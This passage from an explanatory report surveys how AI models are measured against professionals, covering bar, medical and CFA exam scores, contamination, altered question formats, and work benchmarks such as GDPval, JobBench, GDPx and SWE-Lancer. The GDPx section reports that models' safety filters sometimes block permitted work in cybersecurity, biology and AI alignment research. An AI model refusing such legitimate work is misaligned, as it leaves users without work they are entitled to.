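Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice half, with 50 runs, and got nearly the same accuracy as the original (75.6% against 75.7%). Changing the instructions made more difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when also given sample questions, worked answers and a reminder that this was the bar exam. Among first-time takers, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles, a bigger change than the one from switching the comparison group from July takers to first-time takers.

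GPT-4 was still a substantial improvement on GPT-3.5, which scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time takers and no higher than anyone who passed. The law partner's difficulty is that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general legal principles and not the law of any particular state, so a model could score 298 without knowing the rules that bind the firm's clients.

### Medicine

Language models began to pass medical licensing exams around early 2023, when Kung and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on the US Medical Licensing Examination. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a study of Spain's exam for specialist training, notes that by then models often passed such exams by a wide margin.

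Most later studies use MedQA, a public collection of questions in the style of the US exam. Its test set has 1,273 questions with four options each, and the pass mark for people is about 60%. GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026, and all of them passed. The two best, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 94.7%. Only two of the six smaller models reached the level of human experts. Small models matter to hospitals that can't send patient records to an outside company. The highest score so far is 96.9%, which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol achieved in October 2026, missing 40 questions, in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026).

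Results from other countries are similar. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four leading models from 2025 on the 793 questions of Japan's national medical exams for 2019 and 2025. They scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Three of the models did significantly worse on questions with images than on those without, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on both.

Each of these questions supplies the facts of the case and, as Freyer and colleagues point out, is written on the assumption that they are enough to settle it. A real patient's records may leave the diagnosis open. The questions also list the possible answers, which doctors have to do themselves in practice. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested that skill separately by giving 21 models the details of 29 standard cases in stages. Medical students marked the replies against a reference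 manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. HealthDay reported in *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) that the models usually got the final diagnosis right but did worse at listing the diagnoses worth considering.

An exam mark also doesn't show whether a model can identify the answers it is likely to get wrong. Freyer and colleagues also tested 13 "decision models", which choose among fixed options and attach a probability to each. Among answers given a probability of at least 90%, two of the models, JEV and Solar Decide, both assigned an average probability of 98%, but JEV was right 98% of the time and Solar Decide 89%. A hospital that accepted such answers without review would get very different error rates from the two models. It would also need a trial with real users to learn how well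 patients or doctors do when they use a model.

### Finance

Investment analysts and fund managers often hold the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification, which requires three exams. Level I consists of standalone multiple-choice questions on basic knowledge. Level II bases its questions on cases several paragraphs long, most of them with tables. Level III adds written answers about building and managing portfolios.

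Language models passed the three levels of the CFA exam in order. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in a 2023 study ChatGPT failed the first two levels and GPT-4 passed only Level I. In 2024 GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus passed Levels I and II. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues, July 2025) reports that several leading models comfortably passed mock versions of Level III, though their essay scores varied a lot. Patel and colleagues then gave six newer models 980 mock questions across the three levels, and all six models passed all three.

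| Exam | Best score, December 2025 | Model | Assumed pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 97.6% | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 70% |
| Level II | 94.3% | GPT-5 | 60% |
| Level III, multiple choice | 86.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% (average of both parts) |
| Level III, written | 92.0% | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 63% (average of both parts) |

These models are now a year old, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

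*Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) explains that the CFA Institute does not publish its pass marks, so the marks used in these studies are guesses. Shetty and colleagues set the mark for Level III at 65%. The choice of mark does not change the result for the best models, but GPT-4o averaged 63.2% on Patel's version when told to answer directly, so it would fail at 65% but pass by the other, lower standard.

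The written scores are the least reliable. The Level III questions came from a test preparation company, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, marked the answers. AI graders tend to favour long answers, which may explain some of the rise in Gemini 3.0 Pro's written score from 86.6% to 92.0% when its instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the written part in the 2024 study and 66.7% in the 2025 study, which used different mock exams and possibly a different version of the model. The difference between those two scores is as large as the range among the six newer models.

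Ethics remained the hardest subject for most of the newer models at the first two levels. On Level II, GPT-5 missed four of 24 ethics questions and Grok 4 missed 11. In one case, an analyst and his supervisor build a portfolio model for their own use. After their employer turns it down, they sell it to a pension manager and tell the employer. GPT-5 had the relevant rules right but misapplied them, and answered that both had broken the rules because they lacked prior written consent. According to the answer key, they had done nothing wrong, since they had offered the model to the firm first and disclosed the sale.

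Patel and colleagues conclude that these models "surpass the expertise required of entry-level to mid-level financial analysts". In Kane's terms, this is an extrapolation, and they offer no evidence for it from analysts' work. The exams provide the case and its tables, whereas an analyst has to decide which company reports to read and whether to believe their forecasts.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

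A model may also pass because it trained on the test material, a problem called contamination. Soon after GPT-4's launch, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) that OpenAI might have tested the model on such material. Their evidence came from Codeforces, a website that hosts dated programming contests. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The programmer Horace He had found that it solved all ten easy problems he tried from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor tried problems from different points in 2021, and GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

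Difficulty is unlikely to explain so sudden a drop, since the easy problems probably did not become much harder within a week. But Narayanan and Kapoor could not repeat the experiment with professional exams, because they knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date. OpenAI had checked its exam questions for overlap by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. This check would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed.

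The bar exam questions may have been less likely than those from the other exams to appear in GPT-4's training data. ABA Journal describes GPT-4's test as the July 2022 exam, which came after the training data cutoff. However, Martínez describes the multiple-choice questions as official ones sold through a reseller, and some of these may be older.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that memorisation is a matter of degree, and that any two bar exam questions are more like each other than like a lawyer's work. A model trained on thousands of old questions may do well on new ones without having learned much that helps in practice. A high score can therefore come from memorised answers or from real but narrow knowledge, without broad competence. If the model has memorised answers, its score should collapse on new questions of the same kind, whereas a model with narrow knowledge should still do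 well on those questions but do worse when their form changes.

### Changing the form of the question

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". 68 questions remained after a clinician checked that this was now the correct choice. All six models scored lower on the altered questions. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost 8.8 and 16.2 percentage points, and the other four lost between 26 and 38.

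Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would not be affected, because the medicine stays the same. That seems too strong, because medical exams ask for the best of several options, and someone who has learned to look for the best may pick a tolerable option when all such options are now marked wrong. People might lose marks for the same reason, but none took the altered test. The figures are also rough, because there were only 68 questions. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from 3 to 19 points.

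Nananukul and Kejriwal made a more drastic change by removing the answer options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model did worse. Two of Google's MedGemma models, which specialise in medicine and had done well for their size on the multiple-choice version, fell furthest. Perhaps they had learned the form of exam questions as well as the medicine from their extra training. Some of the loss must come from the questions, though, because without options a question may have several reasonable answers, and the answer key contains only one.

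*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) combined several changes to the exam questions. Some questions used "none of the answers is correct", and others had their options removed. In a third set, models had to pick out all the true statements, with no credit for a partly correct list. The best of 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, lost 28.4 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 on the Polish ones. Part of the drop is because guessing is less likely to succeed. A guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but four statements can form 15 lists, so a guess is right only about 7% of the time. An AI judge marked the open answers and was more lenient than doctors, accepting 270 of the 743 answers that both marked, while the doctors accepted 220.

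*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the accompanying medical image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the image and 37.7% without it, when guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o mostly refused to answer without the image, which lowered its score but would be better behaviour in a clinic.

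The researchers then kept the right answer but replaced the four wrong ones with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score fell to 20%, the same as guessing. Many of these questions ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so any clue that had helped GPT-5 must have come from the original set of options. GPT-5 may have seen that set in training, or it may have learned question writers' habits, such as choosing wrong answers that resemble the right one, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

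| Change to the question | Model | Before | After | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right option becomes "none of the other answers" | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | −8.8 |
| Right option becomes "none of the other answers" | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | −38.2 |
| Options removed | Average of models, September 2026 | 82.3% | 50.9% | −31.4 |
| Necessary image removed | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | −28.6 |
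| Image swapped so that a different option is right | GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | −31.6 |
| Options put in a new order, image kept | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.9% | +4.6 |

Small changes of wording seem to matter less than they used to. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell altered some details of a business school exam question in a way that would not mislead a person, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got it wrong. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article put the altered question to GPT-4, which answered correctly every time. That is only one question, but GPT-5 also did no worse when the answer options were reordered, and its small gain was probably due to chance.

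Larger changes to a question's format still lower newer models' accuracy. The reasoning models in Bedi's experiment lost the least accuracy, but every model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested more than a year later did worse when the answer options were removed. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, so we don't know how much accuracy those models would lose.

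### Memory or narrow knowledge

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested directly whether models had memorised the questions. They showed each model only the four options and asked it to write the question, which the strongest models managed about one time in four. This is an imperfect test of memory, because a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options. But the models were about as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct as on the rest, which is evidence against memory explaining their scores. Lasik and colleagues likewise found little sign of contamination in the Polish exams, where the change of form had lowered the best model's score by around 30 points.

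New questions provide a stricter check. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six leading models from late 2025 write 50 difficult exam questions each for one another. The researchers found no copies or near copies of these questions in public question sets. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, and five doctors scored 85.6% on a sample of 90 questions.

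The design somewhat favours the models, because a question got into the exam only if at least four of the same six models judged it valid and medically accurate. This tends to exclude questions on which the models disagree with the answer key. Still, there was no drop like GPT-4's from ten out of ten to zero. Results are similar on private questions. Patel and colleagues used recent mock exams available only to paying customers, and the best scores on the first two levels were still above 94%. This evidence is weaker, because paraphrases of those questions may have reached the training data.

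Recent medical scores therefore look much more like narrow knowledge than memorised answers. A model that reliably chooses the right diagnosis from four could help a doctor who has already narrowed the list to four, and a law partner who knows which two doctrines might apply could ask a model to choose between them. But a junior lawyer would also have to identify those two doctrines, and a multiple-choice exam can't test whether a model would.

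### The case for using exams

Exams are cheap to run. In the tests by Freyer and colleagues, the cheapest general language model cost about five cents per thousand questions, and a computer can mark multiple-choice answers against a key. A researcher can repeat the exam for every new model, with several versions of the instructions, and see how much the score changes. Martínez could check Katz's multiple-choice result with 50 new runs, but checking the essays to the same standard would have required trained graders.

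Professional exams also provide far more human data than researchers could afford to collect. Tens of thousands of people take the bar exam each year, and the examiners work to keep scores comparable between sittings, so Martínez could replace one reference population with another without testing any lawyers. Prem and colleagues, by contrast, had only five doctors and 90 questions. The doctors scored 85.6% and the models scored 94.4%. A question counted as correct for the models if at least three of the six got it right. The gap of nearly nine points was not statistically significant because the study could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

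Finally, the results are hard to dismiss. Bar examiners wrote the exam for law graduates, so nobody can say that an AI company designed it to make its product look good. GPT-3.5 had failed it a few months earlier, which showed that a language model could fail. Even on Martínez's least favourable comparison, which included only people who had passed, GPT-4 scored at the 45th percentile. In March 2023, a score on a new set of office tasks would have been much easier to dismiss, because there would have been no record of how thousands of people had done on them.

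## Blind comparisons of AI and expert work on set tasks

GDPval is a benchmark of office tasks that OpenAI released in September 2025. Because a new test has no human results for comparison, OpenAI paid experienced professionals to write tasks from their own line of work and complete them. Other professionals then compared that work with the output of AI models. The benchmark is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, because OpenAI used GDP figures to choose the occupations.

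### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, including finance, health care, manufacturing and government. From each sector, they took up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To identify these, they had GPT-4o label the tasks listed for each occupation in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, after weighting for how relevant, important and frequent each task was. GDPval may therefore leave up to 40% of the work in any of these occupations untested.

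OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten of the professionals who applied to write tasks. Those it accepted had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, and they wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI's models screened the drafts for problems, such as tasks that looked as if they would take only five minutes, and then at least three people reviewed each draft. A generalist checked that it met the project's rules, someone from the occupation checked that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied, and a third reviewer sent it back for changes until it was good enough.

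Each task consists of a written request, the expert's own work and, in about two thirds of cases, reference files. In an example reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the audio technician of a touring band must draw a one-page stage plan for five musicians. The request specifies who needs which microphone and loudspeaker, where the drummer's monitor should stand, and that the front of the stage should be at the bottom of the page. OpenAI has made 220 tasks public, five per occupation. The median of these takes an expert five hours and is worth about $175 at typical wages.

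OpenAI used these 220 tasks for its main results. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. A comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The *win-or-tie rate* is the share of comparisons in which the grader rates the model's work at least as good as the expert's.

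The comparisons were not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who recognised these habits could have favoured or penalised AI work. Graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

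### From 48% to 85%

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, and GPT-5 came second. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the leading models were "approaching parity with human professionals on many tasks". Five months later, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) put the top rate at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's rate seems to be the most recent top result against human experts.

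These figures depend on how ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. The standard GPT-5.2, set to reason for as long as possible, won 50% and tied 21%. The gap between them is ten percentage points if only wins count and three if ties count too. Epoch AI charts wins alone by default. In their article for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties, because an expert's work may leave little room for improvement. Including ties also makes more sense for an employer, who gains from work that equals the expert's if it costs less.

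Comparisons with experts have since become harder to find. OpenAI's July launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), replaced the win-or-tie rate with a rating from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis gives models the 220 public tasks and has a panel of judges compare their work in pairs. The firm converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, contain no GDPval score.

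GPT-5.6 Sol had a rating of 1,748 in July, compared with 1,494 for GPT-5.5. On the usual Elo formula, Sol should win about 81% of comparisons between the two. Models have therefore improved a good deal since GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%, but these comparisons don't include experts' work, so the ratings don't measure how often the newer models still lose to a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November with 1,866, but its lead over the next two models was too small to tell which of the three was best. The tasks have also been public since 2025, so developers may have trained newer models on them.

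### Why models lost

Graders had to explain their choices in writing. For the paper's later version, Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the explanations by type of error. The table adds up their detailed categories for the 2025 models and shows the totals as shares of all the work each model submitted.

| Error in the model's work | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
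| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing content or files, or the wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken layout or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Responses from Gemini and Grok often lacked a promised file or didn't use the data supplied. Factual errors seem rare, but the table probably understates them because a grader notices a missing slide more easily than a wrong figure. The law partner would worry most about mistakes that are hard to spot, such as a real case cited for a point it doesn't support.

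The errors in the table appear in only 18% of GPT-5's work, although it lost about 61% of its comparisons. The expert's work may have just been better in many of the other losses. New graders reviewed a set of GPT-5's losses and rated about half of them acceptable but weaker than the expert's version. They rated 29% bad or worse, including 3% that would be catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They preferred GPT-5's work in the remaining 23%.

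Some of the faults were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. These disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting. They also let the model download web pages and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. With these changes, graders preferred its work about five percentage points more often. The original scores therefore understated what the model could do with better *elicitation*, the effort testers put into getting its best performance.

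### The time saved

Axios also reported that models could complete the tasks "roughly a hundred times faster" than experts. For GPT-5 the figure was 90, which is an expert's working time divided by the time the model took to produce its files. But someone also has to check those files and do the task again if they aren't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore imagine an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the failures from scratch. The expected time per task is

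$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time needed for review, $w$ is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, and $H$ is the expert's time without a model.

On the 220 tasks, $H$ averages 404 minutes and $R$ averages 109. Dividing 404 by 90 gives about 4.5 minutes for $M$. GPT-5's $w$ is 39.0%. The paper defines $w$ as the share of comparisons that the model wins outright, but Aigazine gives 38.8% as the share that GPT-5 won or tied, so the figure probably includes ties. With these values,

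$$T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61\times 404 \approx 360\text{ minutes}$$

and the expert works 404/360, or 1.12 times, as fast as before. The saving in cost shrinks in the same way, from 474 times to 1.18. Most of the 360 minutes goes on redoing failures and most of the rest on review, so the model's own speed hardly matters. If GPT-5 produced its files instantly, the gain would rise only to 1.14.

Trying the model first saves time only if $M+R$ is less than $wH$, which here requires $w$ to be above about 28%. GPT-4o's $w$ was 12.5%, so an expert who tried it first would have taken longer than one who worked without it.

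At the newest rate of 84.9%, the same formula gives a gain of 2.3. That assumes $M$ is still 4.5 minutes, which may be too low because newer models often work for longer. The news aggregator Briefly quotes OpenAI as saying GPT-5.2 works at more than 11 times the speed of experts, which allows up to 37 minutes per task.

| Share good enough ($w$) | Gain if the model takes 4.5 minutes | Gain if it takes 37 minutes |
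|---|---|---|
| 39.0% (GPT-5, 2025) | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| 74% (February 2026) | 1.85 | 1.61 |
| 84.9% (April 2026) | 2.32 | 1.95 |
| 100% | 3.56 | 2.77 |

The last row gives the maximum gain when an expert spends 109 minutes on each review. Every piece of work is good enough, so nobody has to redo anything, and the gain is $H/(M+R)$. A better model can't raise this maximum, but faster review can. If review took half as long, the gain at 84.9% would be 3.4, nearly as much as a flawless model would give at the current review time.

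### When reviewers miss failures

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches only a share $c$ of them. The expert then redoes only those, and the expected time becomes

$$T = M + R + c(1-w)H$$

Work goes faster when the reviewer misses failures. If the reviewer catches only 70% of GPT-5's failures, the speed gain rises from 1.12 to 1.41, but 18% of all tasks are delivered with work that should have failed. A reviewer who approves everything gets the maximum gain of 3.56 from any equally fast model, however bad its work is. A firm that measures only the time saved would therefore see careless review as an improvement.

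Whether the firm saves anything depends on what a missed failure costs. At GPT-5's rate and 70% detection, the firm saves 118 minutes per task, but it loses all of that if a missed failure takes about 11 hours to fix on average. If $w$ is 84.9% and detection stays at 70%, only 4.5% of tasks go out with a missed failure, and the break-even repair time rises to about 91 hours. A memo that relies on an overturned case could cost a client far more than that. If stronger models make more convincing mistakes, as Reynolds suggests, $c$ will fall as $w$ rises. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

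Other assumptions make the gain look too small. The formula counts every lost comparison as a failure, but many of GPT-5's losing responses were usable. If the expert redid only the 29% of losing responses that graders rated bad or catastrophic, the gain would be 2.2. An expert may also be able to repair a document without starting again. The formula also leaves out the review that firms give to work done by people.

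Using average values, by contrast, overstates the gain. Models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer, so failures waste more time than they would if every task were of average length. In an invented example, half the tasks take 104 minutes and GPT-5 succeeds on 49% of them, while the other half take 704 minutes and it succeeds on 29%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the gain drops from 1.12 to 1.04.

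The inputs are uncertain as well. Experts estimated $H$, and elsewhere the paper gives the average for the same 220 tasks as 9.5 hours, which would raise GPT-5's gain to about 1.24. $R$ comes from graders who were comparing pieces of work, whereas a reviewer at a firm reads only one. That reviewer may already know the client but has no expert's version to show what is missing. The gain of 2.3 at the newest rate is best read as a sign that checking now takes the largest share of the time. Researchers have to time people who use models to find out how much time they save in practice.

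### Cluttered files and strict marking

GDPval supplies the files that each task needs and little else. In APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, the model works on a simulated office computer with applications and many files, most of them irrelevant to the task, and must find the ones it needs. The 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours on average. Brand and Burnham describe one legal task in which the model must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The folders also contain another client's documents and privacy laws from outside the European Union.

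About nine in ten tasks require a written answer, which an AI judge marks against a *rubric*, a list of separate requirements. The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 30%. That isn't directly comparable with 74% on GDPval, which measures graders' preferences rather than success against a rubric. Mercor also used language models to make its tasks harder, so they may be less typical of the professions than they look. Brand and Burnham suspect that the score understates what the model could do. Its *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools, offered 79 tools, many of which repackaged standard programs that models could already use.

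Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, also used cluttered files, but they chose tasks based on what workers wanted to hand over. They drew on WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to take over the duties of their own occupations. Li and colleagues ranked the occupations that averaged above 3 by total wages and kept 35. Experts recruited online then drafted 130 tasks with help from AI, half of them in an easier set.

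Checking facts against reference material was one of the duties that reporters most wanted to delegate. The JobBench task based on this duty requires the model to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits and prepare material for a story. In the GDPval task chosen for comparison, the model writes an article from a packet of sources that someone has already put together. The pair illustrates how much of a job can come before the part that a test covers, though a single pair of tasks isn't much evidence about the two benchmarks.

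JobBench also has stricter marking. A task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria on average, grouped into chains that follow a line of reasoning, and a model gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion in a chain of five, independently of the others, it would complete the chain only 59% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the harder tasks, with 45.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 42.7%. On GDPval the order was reversed, with GPT-5.5 at 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3%. Either benchmark's score could mislead someone who took it as the share of office work a model can do.

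The scaffold affected scores here too. GPT-5.4 got 38.9% with OpenAI's own coding software and 33.1% with another program. Li and colleagues also kept only tasks on which various agents had collectively passed more than 90% of the marking chains over repeated runs. This ensures fair marking, because the agents have shown that the criteria can be met. But it also removes tasks that no model could do, so the score probably overstates how well models handle the work that workers want to delegate.

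### Choosing which work to test

An overall score on any of these benchmarks is a weighted average:

$$\bar{w}=\sum_k a_k w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the model's score in occupation $k$ and $a_k$ is the weight given to that occupation. GDPval uses GDP and wages to choose which occupations to include, but each occupation then supplies five public tasks and gets the same weight, 1/44. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tasks in an occupation whose workers earn a total of $190 billion a year and on 50% in one whose workers earn $10 billion. Equal weights give an average of 70%, while weighting by wages gives 88%. The headline rate therefore does not measure the share of GDP, or even of wages in those 44 occupations, that a model could earn.

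The choice of tasks within an occupation matters just as much. The experts based tasks on work they had done rather than on a random sample of their working days. The 220 public tasks cover 208 (14%) of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. They cover broad categories better, including 25 of 35 skills. Only five of the public tasks are for lawyers, too few to learn much about legal work from the results.

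SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that released its own benchmark, GDPx, in November 2026, objects to sampling by GDP. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's effects are very uneven across the economy and will become more so. They say many tasks don't justify the price of the strongest models, so a benchmark meant to track those models should focus on the fields where they will matter most. The 206 tasks in GDPx cover 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and quantitative trading, and leave out industries such as government and real estate.

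| Benchmark | How its makers chose the work | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Large sectors, then mostly digital occupations with high total wages | 1,320 | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Three highly paid professions | 480 | 30% (February 2026) |
| JobBench | Duties that workers want to delegate | 130 | 45.9% (2026) |
| GDPx | Fields where the strongest models should be most valuable | 206 | 19.3% (November 2026) |

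GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The low scores leave plenty of room to tell future models apart. They are low partly because tasks in law and finance earn no partial credit, and because the models' safety filters sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment research. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those last three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They think either ranking can be defended, since a buyer can't use a model that refuses the work, but a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

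Sampling by market value seems right for comparing the most expensive models, but wrong for estimating how many people's work AI could affect. A labour ministry would care about government and real estate because many people work in them, even if a cheap model could do the tasks. GDPval's selection is also easier to check because anyone can look up GDP shares and wages, whereas SemiAnalysis chose the fields in GDPx using its own judgment about where AI will be valuable.

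Workers' wishes are useful evidence of where a tool would be welcome. Li and colleagues also present their selection of tasks as favouring "enhancement, not replacement", but a choice of tasks can't guarantee that outcome. If a model could do all the fact-checking that reporters dislike, a newspaper might give them more time for interviews or employ fewer of them.

### What the set tasks leave out

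In their February comparison, Brand and Burnham expected AI to become more useful in practice as scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents rose, but argued that even very high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. They said the same of the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. One reason is that the tasks come with complete instructions. The band's technician knows exactly what the management wants on the page, whereas a real manager might ask for "something to send to the venues".

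Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much detailed instructions matter by cutting GPT-5's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find particular data in the files and how to lay out the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. But the graders had rated about 89% of the original requests as well specified, meaning that they matched the level of detail expected in real work, and only about 3% as overspecified. Perhaps experts consider a request clear when they already know the background. The graders also came mostly from the same pool as the task writers, so they may have shared their idea of how much detail is normal.

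The tests also allow only one exchange. The model receives the request and submits its files, with no chance to show the client a draft and learn that the client wanted something else. A single follow-up message might have fixed many of the models' errors in GDPval, such as a missing section, so in this respect the test may understate what people could get from a model. Models also get no credit for asking the right question at the start, which is a large part of a junior lawyer's work.

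Each task is also separate from the rest of the business. An employee has to know the company's policies, what it promised a customer last year and which of two urgent requests to handle first. GDPval removes confidential and personal details and excludes tasks that require a company's own software or communication with colleagues. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how closely this artificial clutter resembles a real office.

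The last problem, which gets worse with time, is that more than half of the GDPval tasks require web research, and web pages change. Brand and Burnham tested the links in the public tasks and found dead links in two of them. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still to come, but a model that searches the web today can find out what happened. A higher score in late 2026 could therefore come partly from hindsight, while the expert's version stays the same.

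### The case for set tasks

Set tasks are useful partly because they can measure what AI can do sooner than economic data can. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that technologies such as electricity took decades to spread through the economy, so figures on adoption and growth arrive long after the technology can do the work. If someone pays for the grading, a benchmark can show within days of a model's release that the model writes reports as well as experienced professionals. The benchmark can't show that firms will use the model, but a government that waited for employment figures would have much less time to prepare.

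Blind comparisons also test much that exams leave out. A multiple-choice question can't show that a model fails to attach the spreadsheet or produces slides with text running off the edge. In the 2025 comparisons, such faults hurt the models' results more than factual errors did, and developers could work on them once graders had described them. A professional who looks at the finished work can also judge tone, structure and relevance, which have no answer key.

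The limits that Brand and Burnham describe matter less to someone who only wants to delegate well-defined tasks. They expect high scores to accompany a change like the one programmers have already seen, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. The law partner could use GDPval's requests as examples of how to brief a model, and copy its grading method. An associate and a model would each write memos on 20 of the firm's past research requests, and another lawyer would compare each pair without knowing which memo was the model's. At a little over an hour per comparison, the grading would take about three days.

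## Whole projects and real assignments

*SWE-Lancer*, a benchmark that OpenAI released in February 2025, scores a model by how much a client actually paid freelancers for the jobs the model completes. Samuel Miserendino and colleagues collected 1,488 software jobs that Expensify, which makes expense-tracking software, had posted on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature and were worth $1 million in total.

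In some of the jobs the model writes code, and tests written by professional engineers check whether the program works for a user. In the others it acts as a manager and picks one of the proposals that freelancers submitted for a job. It earns the price of the job if the company's real manager made the same choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, earned about $208,000 of the $501,000 available in the public half of the benchmark.

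| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, public half | Share of jobs done | Earned | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 26.2% | $58,000 | $236,000 |
| Choosing a proposal | 44.9% | $150,000 | $265,000 |

Prices are useful as weights because a market set them. Expensify raised its offer if no freelancer could solve a problem, so expensive jobs tend to be hard. A count of completed jobs would give the $32,000 feature and a $50 fix equal weight.

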